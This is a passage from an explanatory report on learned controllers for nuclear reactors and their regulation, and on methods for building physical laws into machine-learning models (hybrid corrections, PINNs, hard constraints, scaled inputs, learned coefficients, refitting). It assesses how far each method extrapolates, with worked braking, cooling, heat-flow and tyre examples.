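A bad controller could also cause needless shutdowns. Each one is safe in itself but stresses equipment and takes a power station off the grid. Operators who saw several in a month might stop using the controller or be tempted to loosen the shutdown thresholds.

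### What regulators require

US design rules have assumed for decades that control systems will fail. They require enough separation between control and protection systems that the failure of a control component leaves a complete protection system in working order. They also require protection against control malfunctions, such as the accidental withdrawal of rods, and a core whose physical feedback counters a rapid rise in reactivity. These rules were written for conventional controllers, but they also limit the damage a learned controller could do.

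Protection systems are the best argument for allowing learned control of a reactor, because the controller need not be perfect if the protection system works whatever the controller does. But protection depends on assumptions about the state of the plant before the protection system acts, and the controller helps to determine that state.

In a 2023 plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorted uses of AI by how much the machine decides. At the lowest level, the machine informs human decisions, as NIVA does. At higher levels, it makes decisions under human supervision, and at the highest it acts without human intervention. The PUR-1 trial is near the level where the machine decides under human supervision.

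In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles for developers. The regulators treat a system's risk as depending on its autonomy and the consequences of failure, and they recommend building on established nuclear safety engineering. Under this approach, a document search and a rod controller pose very different risks, even if both use the same kind of network. The principles are advisory and set no numerical standard for a learned controller to meet.

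A gap analysis for the NRC, also from 2024, identified places where the agency's existing guidance might not fit AI, including guidance that assumes a person will carry out an action by hand. Some of the guidance on periodic testing may also need changes. This matters for learned models because a software update can change the behaviour of every copy at once, as it can in a fleet of robotaxis.

INL says its PUR-1 system fits the NRC's requirements because it operates alongside the reactor's safety controls and does not replace them. That is a reasonable basis for a trial on a tiny reactor with staff nearby. A remote reactor with few staff would depend much more on the controller to keep the plant within the limits assumed in its safety analysis.

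## How is physical knowledge built into a learned model?

The physical laws for braking cars, cooling objects and chain reactions are already known. Designers can put such a law into a learned model by training the model to correct the law's predictions, penalizing violations of the law during training, building the law into the model's structure, using it to choose the inputs, learning the coefficients of its equation, or testing each new case against it. For safety, it matters whether the law still holds on inputs far from the training data.

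A soft constraint, usually a penalty during training, pushes the model's predictions toward a physical law, but the trained model may still violate it. A hard constraint is part of the model's structure and holds for every input. The prediction can still be wrong, because most laws determine only part of the answer. For example, conservation of energy limits how high a pendulum can rise, but not how long each swing takes.

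### A formula plus a learned correction

A hybrid model adds a learned correction r to a physics-based formula f:

prediction = f(x) + r(x)

Designers train r on the gaps between the formula's predictions and the measurements. Suppose an engineer uses the braking formula with a grip of 0.8, but the test car's grip is 0.7. A ReLU network learns the gap perfectly from drives at up to 25 m/s and extends it in a straight line at higher speeds. At 35 m/s, the true braking distance is 89.3 metres.

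| Model | Prediction at 35 m/s | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 78.1 m | 11.2 m |
| Network alone, trained on the same drives | 82.0 m | 7.3 m |
| Hybrid | 88.4 m | 0.9 m |

The hybrid does best because the correction changes much less with speed than the whole braking distance does. At 25 m/s, each extra metre per second adds 3.6 metres to the braking distance but only 0.46 metres to the correction. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) argues more generally that if the formula captures the main trend, the correction varies less and is easier for a network to learn.

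However, nothing constrains the correction far from the data. If a few noisy measurements near 25 m/s tilted the network's last straight piece, the correction might fall by a metre for each extra metre per second. The hybrid would then predict 73.8 metres at 35 m/s, which is worse than the formula alone. Starting from the formula does not prevent this. *Enhancing analytical photon transport in turbid media through physics-guided neural network corrections* (2026) initially sets the network's last layer to zero, so the untrained hybrid matches the formula exactly, but training then moves the hybrid away from the formula.

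One safeguard is to cap the correction:

prediction = f(x) + α × tanh(r(x))

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction cannot differ from the formula by more than α. *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026) uses such a cap, though its baseline is a curve fitted to earlier solutions rather than a physical formula. Another safeguard is to multiply the correction by a weight that is 1 among the training data and fades to 0 away from them, so that the prediction returns to the formula there.

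Both safeguards limit how far the hybrid's prediction can be from the formula's, but the formula itself can be wrong. At 35 m/s, a cap of 8 metres would prevent the hybrid from predicting more than 86.1 metres, which is at least 3 metres short of the true value. If the correction had faded out completely, the prediction would be 11.2 metres short. Fading out the correction makes sense only if the designer has reason to trust the formula more than the correction in the new conditions.

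The correction in this example also hid a mistake, because the hybrid matches the test drives so well that nobody would notice the engineer had entered the wrong grip. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, argue that a flexible correction should not be able to conceal wrong physics. They modelled a pendulum with a standard approximation that works only for small swings, and designed a correction that could not imitate the approximation. The correction halved the error when they pushed the pendulum moderately hard. When they pushed it much harder, the hybrid was about 90 percent off, like the approximation alone. They count this as a good result, because an engineer would see that the physics no longer applied.

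*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) presents a method that looks for the smallest correction that makes the formula fit the data. If the engineer let the grip vary too, this method would move it to 0.7 and shrink the correction to zero. The size of any remaining correction indicates how incomplete the formula is. In the paper's pendulum experiments, this size was 8.5 for a complete formula and 132 and 623 for two incomplete ones.

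Some hybrids feed the formula's output to the network as an extra input, as *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes for 3D printing. The network then produces the whole prediction, which need not follow the formula far from the training data. In the braking example, a network that multiplied the formula's output by 1.14 would be right at any speed, but another network could fit the same drives using only the speed and fail at 35 m/s.

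### A penalty for breaking the law

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) has an extra term in its loss function:

loss = data error + λ × equation violation

The number λ sets the weight of the physics. Take a cup of coffee that cools by the law dT/dt = −k(T − Tₛ), where Tₛ is the temperature of the room. The network takes a time t and outputs a temperature N(t). At any time, its violation of the law is

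dN/dt + k(N − Tₛ)

which is zero if the network obeys the law. Training squares this violation, averages it over a list of chosen times, the check points, and adds it to the error on the measured temperatures.

The method's main attraction is that check points need no measurements. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (Teodorescu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a PINN that estimates temperatures inside a cylindrical battery. It learned from temperatures at the surface and the centre, and the heat equation supplied information about the layers between them.

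The law has no effect where there are no check points. Suppose the coffee starts at 90 °C in a 20 °C room with k = 0.1 per minute, and all the check points fall in the first ten minutes. After ten minutes the coffee is at about 46 °C. A network that continued in a straight line from there would predict −6 °C after half an hour, but the true temperature would be 23.5 °C. This prediction breaks the cooling law by about 5 degrees per minute, but training included no check at that time. Many PINNs use smooth units whose output levels off far from the data, but the temperature it settles at is arbitrary.

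*BEACONS* (2026) cites studies in which PINN predictions differed significantly from the truth outside the time range used in training. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that a penalty does not guarantee that the model obeys the physical law everywhere, even during training.

The designer can also put check points well beyond the measurements, for example over the first two hours. A PINN can therefore predict beyond its data, but only as far as its check points extend, and only if the law and its coefficients stay the same. A cup with a different k would need a new network, or one that takes k as an input and has check points across the range of k.

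The data and the equation can also conflict. If the thermometer reads two degrees high, no curve satisfies both the measurements and the cooling law, and λ determines how closely the model follows each. Riemer-Sørensen, Michalowska and Eidnes (2026) warn in *What does it take to bring physics-informed machine learning to industry?* that this conflict can make training unstable, and note that real sensors often have biases, delays and missing values.

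### Why penalty training can fail

A PINN may not find the right answer even at its check points. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested PINNs on simple equations with known solutions. One equation describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β × ∂u/∂x = 0

The starting pattern was u = sin x on a loop of length 2π, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt), where β is the speed. For speeds above 10, the error of the physics-informed neural network (PINN) was almost 100 percent.

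Such failures can go unnoticed partly because the equation has easy wrong solutions. A flat surface, with u = 0 everywhere, satisfies the equation exactly, and only the starting pattern rules it out. If a network's output matches that pattern at the start and then fades, it barely violates the equation at most check points.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the failure to training, because the networks were large enough to represent the right solution. As the speed rises, the loss becomes a more rugged function of the network's parameters, and the training algorithm gets stuck. Changing λ did not solve the problem. A smaller λ made the loss easier to minimise, but the resulting networks did not satisfy the equation.

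Starting with an easy version of the problem did help. The researchers trained the network at a low speed, then raised the speed step by step, each time continuing from the parameters they had just found.

| Speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

Another remedy was to have the model predict a short stretch of time, then start the next prediction from the end of that stretch. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, this cut the error from 96 percent to under 3 percent in the hardest case.

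Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, give a different explanation. Most networks train with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a relative change smaller than about one part in 8 million. The standard training algorithm for PINNs stops when its steps become very small, and with 32-bit numbers it stops too early. When the researchers switched a failed network to 64-bit numbers and continued training, the loss fell only a little further but the error dropped steeply. At a speed of 50, ordinary training with 64-bit numbers cut the error from 69 percent to 0.6 percent.

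This is strong evidence that the training algorithm was not trapped, because more precise numbers alone should not have freed it. But the claim that precision explains all the known failures is based on four test equations. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) also lists sharp fronts, rapid oscillations and several interacting physical processes among the common causes of failure.

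According to *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022), equations with higher derivatives are also difficult because they amplify noise in the network's predictions, especially early in training. The heat equation, for example, contains a second derivative. A ripple of a hundredth of a degree that repeats every 10 centimetres hardly affects the temperature, but its second derivative reaches 39 degrees per square metre, so training reacts mostly to the ripple.

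A low loss therefore does not prove that a PINN is right. Teodorescu and colleagues trained two PINNs to predict how lithium spreads inside a battery, without any measured or simulated concentrations. The loss fell to a low value while the error rose. Adding a single known concentration to each round of training was enough to guide one of the networks towards the right solution. Another design, also trained on the equations alone, did much better. It uses one network to process the battery's current over time and another to process position and time, then multiplies their outputs and sums the products.

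These fixes make PINNs more reliable at their check points, but they do not extend the law to places without any.

### Laws in the model's structure

The simplest hard constraints are equations between a model's outputs. Suppose a pipe carries 10 litres per second into a junction with two exits. A network could predict each exit flow separately, but then the flows might not add up to 10. If the network instead predicts the share s of the water that leaves through the first exit, and the model outputs 10s and 10(1 − s), the flows add up to 10 for every input, however unfamiliar.

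Designers can also correct a model's outputs afterwards through projection, which moves them to the nearest values that obey the physical law. If the flows in two pipes must add up to 10 and the model predicts 7 and 5, projection changes them to 6 and 4. If the true flows are 3 and 7, the corrected prediction obeys the law but still puts most of the water in the wrong pipe.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) builds such a projection into the network, so it applies during both training and use. The method requires at least as many outputs as equations, because otherwise the equations would leave nothing for the data to determine. *HardNet++* (2026) extends projection to more complicated laws, for which no simple formula gives the nearest allowed point.

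Differential equations are harder to build in, because they link a function's slopes at every point. Designers can still fix part of the solution. For a rod one metre long with its ends held at 100 °C and 20 °C, the model can be

temperature = 100 − 80x + x(1 − x) × N(x, t)

where x is the position along the rod and N is the network. The last term is zero at both ends, so the end temperatures are right whatever N does. But the middle of the rod is at 60 + N/4 degrees, so an output of 400 would make it 160 °C, which is hotter than either end and physically impossible. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, use a model of this form because small errors at the ends of a rod can spread into the interior when only a penalty controls them.

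#### Energy

A Hamiltonian network learns one function, the system's energy H, and derives the motion from it in a way that keeps H constant. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that such networks cannot by themselves represent friction, so they suit few real machines. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe a more general form:

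dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

Here x is the state of the system, ∇H is the slope of the energy with respect to that state, and u is an outside push that enters through G. Networks learn H, J, R and G. The matrix J moves energy from one form to another, as when a falling pendulum trades height for speed, and R removes energy, as friction does. The designer sets J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ, where S and L are network outputs. With these choices, J can neither create nor destroy energy, and R can only remove it. Without an outside push, the energy changes at the rate

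dH/dt = −(∇H)ᵀR∇H ≤ 0

so the model cannot predict that an undisturbed pendulum will gain energy, even for an input far from its training data.

But H is learned, and it may be wrong outside the range of the training data. A pendulum's potential energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle in radians. At 10 degrees, this differs from θ²/2 by only about a quarter of one percent, so a network trained on small swings might learn θ²/2 instead. At 170 degrees, θ²/2 is more than twice the true value. For a one-metre frictionless pendulum released from rest at that angle, the model would predict a speed of 9.3 m/s at the bottom instead of 6.2, an error of 49 percent, even though it conserves H exactly.

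#### Symmetry and direction

Symmetry can extend a model's range further. A pendulum responds to a push from the left as the mirror image of its response to a push from the right. If the model's output is

½ × [N(push) − N(−push)]

then it has this symmetry exactly, and a network trained only on pushes from one side is just as accurate on pushes from the other. The symmetry tells the designer nothing about stronger pushes.

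Designers can also fix the direction of an effect. If all of a network's weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease, its output cannot fall when an input rises. A braking model of this kind would never predict a shorter stop at a higher speed. But the guarantee is weak, because a prediction that rises with speed can still be wrong, as the straight line fitted to the stopping distances showed.

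Any of these laws can be relied on far from the data only if the system obeys it there. For example, *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one common structure for conserved flows cannot represent systems with sources or sinks. If a pipe leaks, a model that conserves water exactly will be wrong at every input.

### Inputs that make new conditions familiar

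Some unfamiliar conditions are familiar ones on a different scale. Heat spreads along a rod of length L at a rate that depends on the material's diffusivity a. In a standard problem with fixed end temperatures, all that matters is the Fourier number

Fo = a × t / L²

Physical knowledge can be built into a network through the choice of its inputs. For heat flow in a rod, a network can take the Fourier number, which is diffusivity times time divided by length squared, with position and temperature expressed as fractions of their ranges. Data from a steel rod then also apply to a copper one. A 10-centimetre steel rod, with a diffusivity of about 0.000012 square metres per second, has a Fourier number of 0.12 after 100 seconds. A one-metre copper rod, with a diffusivity of about 0.00011, reaches the same number after about 18 minutes. If the network instead had separate inputs for length, time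 and material, the copper rod would be far outside the training range.

Similarly, a braking model can take v²/(μg) as its single input instead of speed. Training drives on dry roads with a grip of 0.8, at speeds up to 25 m/s, cover input values up to 80 metres. Braking from 15 m/s on a wet road with a grip of 0.4 gives 57 metres, so the model can predict a wet stop even though all its data are dry. At 35 m/s on a dry road the input is 156 metres, which is outside the training range. The method helps only with unfamiliar conditions whose input falls within that range.

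A change of coordinates can also help a model extrapolate by turning a curve into a straight line. Yadav and colleagues point out that heat entering a rod reaches a depth proportional to the square root of the Fourier number. ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines well but square roots badly, so the square root of the Fourier number is a better input than the number itself. Even with this input, predicting earlier temperatures from later ones remains hard, because heat flow smooths out sharp differences and small errors grow when a model runs the process backwards.

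The designer has to know all the quantities that matter. If the copper rod also loses heat through its sides, two rods with the same Fourier number can have different temperatures, but the model will predict the same temperature for both. The traffic controller that measured only the length of each queue had the same problem.

### Known equations with learned coefficients

If the form of the law is known but some of its coefficients are not, a network can supply just the coefficients. In a braking model, it could estimate the grip from camera images and the air temperature:

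distance = v²/(2μg), with μ = 0.05 + 0.95 × σ(N)

Here N is the network's output, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so μ always lies between 0.05 and 1. Even for an unfamiliar image, the predicted distance at 35 m/s is between 62.5 and 1,250 metres, and it always grows with the square of the speed.

The guarantee holds, but the range of predicted distances is too wide to be of much use to a driver. Limiting the grip to between 0.4 and 0.8 would keep the prediction between 78 and 156 metres. But on ice with a grip of 0.08 the true distance is about 780 metres, which the model could then never predict. The designer has to choose the grip limits without data from the conditions that matter most.

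Drgoňa and colleagues describe the same idea for traffic. A network predicts another driver's steering and acceleration, and a motion model calculates the resulting path. If the designer limits braking to 8 m/s², the combined model can never predict that a car travelling at 20 m/s will stop in less than 25 metres. It could still predict a left turn when the driver is about to turn right, because the laws of motion don't determine the driver's intention.

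Limits on coefficients can also keep step-by-step forecasts from diverging. In a linear model, each step multiplies the state by a matrix K. Drgoňa and colleagues show how to set a minimum and maximum for the factors by which K can stretch a state. With a maximum below 1, errors cannot build up without limit. But such a model would always predict that a disturbance dies away, so it would be the wrong choice for forecasting the runaway growth of a reactor's power after too much reactivity.

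### Refitting the model to each new case

The methods so far build in the physics before the model is applied to a new case. A model can also use the new case's equation when making the prediction. *One-Shot Transfer Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network on a family of related equations, then keeps every layer except the last. The retained layers supply a set of functions, called features, and the last layer outputs their weighted sum. For a new case, only the weights change, and they are calculated from the new equation instead of new measurements.

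Suppose that training on cups of coffee in ordinary rooms has produced two features, the constant 1 and e^(−0.1t). The new cup starts at 60 °C in a cold store at 5 °C, far outside the training range, but it has the same k of 0.1. The prediction has the form

T(t) = w₁ + w₂ × e^(−0.1t)

Putting this into the cooling law gives 0.1 × w₁ = 0.1 × 5, so w₁ is 5. The starting temperature requires w₁ + w₂ = 60, so w₂ is 55. The result is exactly right, and it uses no measurements from the cold store.

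Real networks have many more features, so the computer chooses the weights w by minimising

‖Aw − b‖² + λ‖w‖²

where A contains the effect of each feature on the equation and on the conditions at the start and at the edges, b contains the values these should have, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. *One-Shot Transfer Learning for Nonlinear PDEs with Perturbative PINNs* (2025) gives the solution as a formula, so the refit takes one calculation instead of a new round of training.

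The formula applies directly only to linear equations, in which no term multiplies the unknown by itself. *PTL-PINNs* (2026) extends it to weakly nonlinear ones. Wei and colleagues use the same kind of refit on nonlinear problems such as fluid flow. They tried 200 network designs and ranked them by accuracy after the refit. For the spreading chemicals, choosing the design with the lowest training error would have missed the best ones.

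The physics holds only approximately, but in the refit it is applied to the new case instead of to points chosen during training. The refit can still fail if the features do not suit the new case. If the cup in the cold store had a k of 0.2, no combination of 1 and e^(−0.1t) would satisfy both the cooling law and the starting temperature. The computer would return the closest fit, and an engineer could calculate the remaining violation and treat it as a warning.

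Training a model to reduce the violation can fail, as *NeuroForge* (2026) found when correcting networks that predict fluid flow. When a computer evaluates an equation on a grid, even the true solution may appear to violate it slightly, so pushing the violation towards zero can move the prediction away from that solution. The paper got good results by using the violation as a test instead, accepting a learned correction only if it did not increase the violation.

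### Choosing a method

The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends considering hard constraints first. It accepts soft constraints where the law need not hold strictly, or where a hard constraint would be too difficult to build or badly slow training. The table shows what each method guarantees and what the designer must know.

| Method | What it guarantees | Where | What the designer must know |
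|---|---|---|---|
| Formula plus correction | Nothing, or a maximum distance from the formula if there is a cap | Everywhere, with a cap | A formula that is roughly right |
| Penalty | Nothing strictly, but usually a small violation | At the check points | The equation and the conditions at the start and edges |
| Structure | One law, such as conservation | Everywhere | That the law applies to this system |
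| Inputs | The same answer for equivalent conditions | Everywhere, but accurate only where the new input is familiar | Every quantity that matters |
| Learned coefficients | The form of the equation and the range of its coefficients | Everywhere | The equation and a realistic range |
| Refitting | Nothing strictly, but a violation that engineers can measure | At the points checked in the new case | The new case's equation, start and edges |

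Designers often combine methods. For example, a model of a power transformer could use a heat equation with a learned cooling coefficient and add a correction of limited size. According to Riemer-Sørensen and colleagues, grid operators keep transformers well below their temperature limits, so their records contain almost no data near those limits. A model that learned only from these records would have to extrapolate near the limits, where operators most need its predictions.

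Building physics into a model is not always worth the effort. The SINTEF researchers also tried a range of models for monitoring the oil level in ship thrusters, where the readings fluctuate with pressure, temperature and the ship's movement. None did better than a straight line fitted over short intervals, which the manufacturer now uses along with a few more complicated algorithms.

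## Does physical knowledge improve predictions outside the training data?

Physical knowledge can greatly improve predictions outside the training data, in some simulations by a factor of more than 100. The gains are largest when the model applies a correct equation to the new conditions. If the equation constrains the model only inside its training range, predictions can be very inaccurate just outside it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which the equation is exactly right, but for a car or a drone it is only approximately right.

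### Applying the equation to the new case

Wei and colleagues' method, NOVA, refits a network to each new case. In their test on two reacting chemicals, all 900 training simulations started from random patterns, while the unfamiliar ones started from geometric shapes. The equations stayed the same, so the change was a covariate shift.

They compared NOVA with two networks that learned only from data: a Fourier neural operator, which works on the waves that make up a pattern, and a U-Net, a design common in image processing. In further tests, on heat and fluid flow, they compared NOVA with only a U-Net. The table shows root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error).

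| Problem and data-only network | Data-only, familiar | Data-only, unfamiliar | NOVA, familiar | NOVA, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, Fourier neural operator | 0.0081 | 0.79 | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Chemicals, U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Heat, U-Net | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.97 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 to 0.030 |
| Fluid flow, U-Net | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.044 | 0.095 |

On the geometric shapes, NOVA's error was about 2 percent of the typical size of the true values. The U-Net did barely better than a model that predicts zero everywhere, and the Fourier neural operator's error was three times that of the zero-predicting model.

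Wei and colleagues also measured how much of this came from the refit. When they trained the network design that NOVA had selected on data alone for 500 rounds, its error on the geometric shapes was 0.31. With only five rounds of training and the refit, the same design's error was 0.0046. Even a design that NOVA had passed over, the one with the lowest training error, reached 0.0092 after a refit. The refit therefore accounted for most of the improvement on unfamiliar cases, and the search for a good design roughly halved the remaining error.

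The fluid-flow test is the closest to an engineering problem, and it shows the smallest gain. The researchers trained on 45 small chips with one to three inlet channels and tested on chips with four. Both models' errors roughly doubled, so NOVA's error was still a fifth of the other model's, as it was on familiar chips. NOVA's largest error at any point was 1.9, in units where the fluid enters at a speed of 1, although this may be an error in pressure rather than speed. Wei and colleagues report an average gain of 99-fold on unfamiliar cases, but the individual gains range from 5-fold to 173-fold.

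NOVA's fivefold lead was still useful. When the researchers used NOVA to steer a program that generates chip designs, a conventional flow solver confirmed that the pressure drop across the chips fell by about 15 percent on average over ten designs. Steering with the U-Net gave no significant improvement.

In all these tests, NOVA used the exact equation that produced the correct answers. If an engineer entered the wrong viscosity or reaction rate, the refit would accurately solve the wrong equation. NOVA also needs the starting state and the conditions at the edges, which are easy to specify in a simulation but often hard to measure in a plant.

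### An equation that covers the whole range

An equation can also help prepare a PINN for conditions that are missing from the data. *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated electricity grid with generators and a battery. The models had to predict the grid's next state, including its voltages and the battery's charge, from its current state and the controller's commands.

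The researchers built two sets of data, one covering the grid's whole range of states. The other recorded runs under two controllers, one acting at random and one already trained, so it contained only the states those controllers reached. The PINN's training used neither set and instead penalised violations of the grid's equations and operating limits at points spread over the whole range. The table compares mean squared errors. Boosted trees and random forests both combine many decision trees.

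| Model | Trained on | Error over the whole range | Error on recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | Equations, whole range | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Boosted trees | Data, whole range | 0.53 | 6.46 |
| Boosted trees | Recorded runs | 92.9 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | Recorded runs | 100.9 | 7.61 |
| Linear regression | Recorded runs | 30,129 | 15.7 |

The models trained on recorded runs failed when tested over the whole range. Boosted trees performed best of all on the recorded runs, but their error was more than 300 times larger over the whole range.

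The PINN's check points already covered every region on which Cestero Portu and colleagues tested it, so the experiment does not quite test their conclusion that the PINN generalizes beyond its training distribution. Boosted trees given equally broad data came close to the PINN over the whole range, although they were 12 times worse on the recorded runs. The study does show that an engineer can sample emergency states from equations without waiting for emergencies, which is a real advantage. The PINN was slightly less accurate when the battery was nearly full or nearly empty.

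### Past the last check point

A stricter test is to use check points only up to a certain time and evaluate the PINN's predictions for later times. *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) reports this test on four equations, with training from time 0 to 0.5 and testing from 0.5 to 1.

On the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid whose waves steepen into a sharp front, the physics-informed neural network (PINN) had an error of 0.3 percent inside the training period and 53 percent outside it. It also did poorly on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the parts of a mixture separate. On two diffusion equations, though, its predictions stayed close to the truth to the end.

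Once a network fitted the training period well, nothing the researchers changed improved its predictions beyond that period. They tried more layers, wider layers, more check points, longer training and a different kind of unit.

Fesser and colleagues explained the poor extrapolation by splitting each solution into waves of different lengths. In the diffusion problems, the waves fade but keep their relative strengths. In the other two problems, strength shifts from some wavelengths to others, and the PINNs did not predict the shift. Many researchers had instead blamed fine detail in the solutions, because networks learn rapid ripples slowly. To separate the two effects, Fesser and colleagues built a problem with many short waves that all fade at the same rate, and PINNs extrapolated it well.

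These successes are less impressive than they look, because a solution that fades evenly is easy to continue. One of the diffusion problems had the solution

u = e⁻ᵗ × sin(πx)

whose height falls from 0.607 at time 0.5 to 0.368 at time 1. Even a straight line drawn from the curve's slope at time 0.5 would be only about 18 percent too low at time 1. A PINN that continues the curve smoothly will do better, whether or not the equation has any effect out there. The researchers also found that the error grew exponentially with time on all four equations, including the easy ones, and they note that four equations are a small sample.

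To improve predictions beyond the training period, Fesser and colleagues trained a network on several versions of the Burgers equation with different viscosities, then adapted its last layer to a new viscosity. This cut the extrapolation error by 51 percent on average when the earlier training covered only times up to 0.5, and by 82 percent when it covered times up to 1. Accuracy inside the training period got worse.

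Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, also retrained only the last layer. They trained PINNs up to time 0.5, then added 80 check points between 0.5 and 0.8 where the network violated the equation most. They tested from 0.8 to 1 and averaged ten runs.

| Equation | Standard PINN | Improved PINN |
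|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 20% | 12% |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 15% | 8% |
| Burgers | 9% | 6% |

The improvement is modest, and part of it comes from applying the equation closer to the test period. The researchers also used the known solution between 0.5 and 0.8 to decide when to stop the main training, which an engineer facing a new problem could not do. Their standard PINN had an error of 9 percent on the Burgers equation, compared with 53 percent in the earlier study. The two studies used different viscosities, test periods and ways of handling the boundaries, so the standard PINN is not a consistent baseline across them.

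Placing check points all the way to time 1 would avoid the difficulty, but the designer may not know the time of interest in advance, or retraining may be too slow, as it could be for a controller. The equation can still help detect unreliable predictions, because a program can compute how much a prediction violates it without knowing the right answer. For the Burgers equation, the average violation rose from 0.008 inside the training period to 1.2 outside it. However, a small violation does not guarantee an accurate prediction, as Teodorescu and colleagues showed with batteries.

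The same limit applies to networks that learn to solve a family of problems. Teodorescu and colleagues describe physics-informed DeepONets, which take a starting pattern or a battery's current as input and predict what follows. These networks are reliable for new inputs similar to those in training, but not for inputs with much finer or coarser detail, because training applies the equation only to the training problems.

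They rate a physics-informed version of the Fourier neural operator the best of three designs at extrapolating, partly because it works at any grid resolution. But the ordinary Fourier neural operator also works at any resolution, and it was the worst model on NOVA's geometric shapes. If the physics-informed version does extrapolate better, its use of the physical equation is a likelier reason than its ability to work at any resolution.

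### Back in time along a heated rod

Yadav and colleagues measured how well networks predict temperatures before and after the period they were trained on, using a problem with a known exact solution. A one-metre rod starts at 20 °C, and one end suddenly jumps to 80 °C. They trained the networks on temperatures between 100 and 900 seconds, then tested them at 90 and 910 seconds.

The researchers compared a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with a recurrent network, which predicts the next state from a sequence of past states. The table gives average errors along the rod, converted to degrees. "Adapted" versions include the researchers' physics-based changes.

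| Model | Error at 90 s | Error at 910 s |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1.43 °C | 0.63 °C |
| PINN | 3.53 °C | 1.70 °C |
| Adapted recurrent network | 0.36 °C | 0.23 °C |
| Adapted PINN | 0.06 °C | 0.06 °C |

The ordinary PINN did worse than the recurrent network in both directions, although only the PINN used the heat equation. At 90 seconds, the rod had warmed by only about 2 degrees on average, so assuming no warming would have been more accurate than the PINN.

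The PINN performed poorly partly because the temperature near the hot end changes extremely fast at early times, which makes it hard to train the network to satisfy the equation there. The researchers eased this by replacing time with its logarithm. They also built the end temperatures into the model's structure and introduced the earliest times gradually during training. Together these changes cut the error at 90 seconds by a factor of about 60.

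The adapted PINN had information that a purely extrapolating model would lack. Its check points included times before 100 seconds, and its training penalised departures from the starting temperature, so the times it had to reconstruct lay between a known start and known data. Its accuracy fell further back in time, with an average error of 0.43 °C at 75 seconds.

Yadav and colleagues also tuned their methods against the exact solution. They take a small step outside the training range, adjust settings such as correction factors until the prediction matches the exact solution, and then take another step. Where there is no exact solution to compare with, they propose continuing the pattern in those settings. This is itself extrapolation, and they published no test of it on a problem with a different solution.

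The results look weaker still when compared with simply copying the temperatures from the nearest end of the training range. The test times are so close to that range that the temperatures had barely changed. Copying the temperatures at 900 seconds would give an average error of about 0.04 °C at 910 seconds, better than any of the four networks. Copying those at 100 seconds would give an error of about 0.11 °C at 90 seconds, better than everything except the adapted PINN. At 75 seconds, copying them would give 0.29 °C and beat the adapted PINN too. The benchmark shows convincingly that a badly posed PINN can fail, but it is poor evidence that the adapted one can extrapolate far.

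### Cars and drones

Real machines are a harder test because no equation describes them exactly. Deep Dynamics, a racing-car model that Chrosniak, Ning and Behl published in 2024, combines known equations with learned coefficients. *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes it in detail. The car's mass and axle positions are known, and a network estimates the tyre coefficients, drivetrain behaviour and resistance to turning from a short history of the car's motion and commands. The equations of motion then give the next speed and rate of turn. A further layer keeps each coefficient within a range that the designer considers physically possible.

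The training data were 13,418 measurements taken 25 times a second from an Indy racing car, or about nine minutes of driving. So little data can be enough because the network doesn't have to learn mechanics.

The tyres show what such a model can and can't carry into new conditions. In a corner, a tyre travels in a slightly different direction from the one in which it points, and the angle between the two is the slip angle. The sideways force grows in proportion to the slip angle at first, then levels off as the tyre slides. Engineers often use a formula of this kind, here in simplified form:

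F = D × sin(C × arctan(B × α))

Here α is the slip angle in radians, F is the sideways force as a share of the load on the tyre, D is its peak value, and B and C set the shape of the curve. Two hypothetical tyres both have C = 1.5. One has B = 10 and D = 1, as on a grippy road, and the other has B = 20 and D = 0.5, as on a slippery one.

| Slip angle | Force, grippy road | Force, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
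| 0.5° | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| 2° | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 8° | 0.99 | 0.48 |

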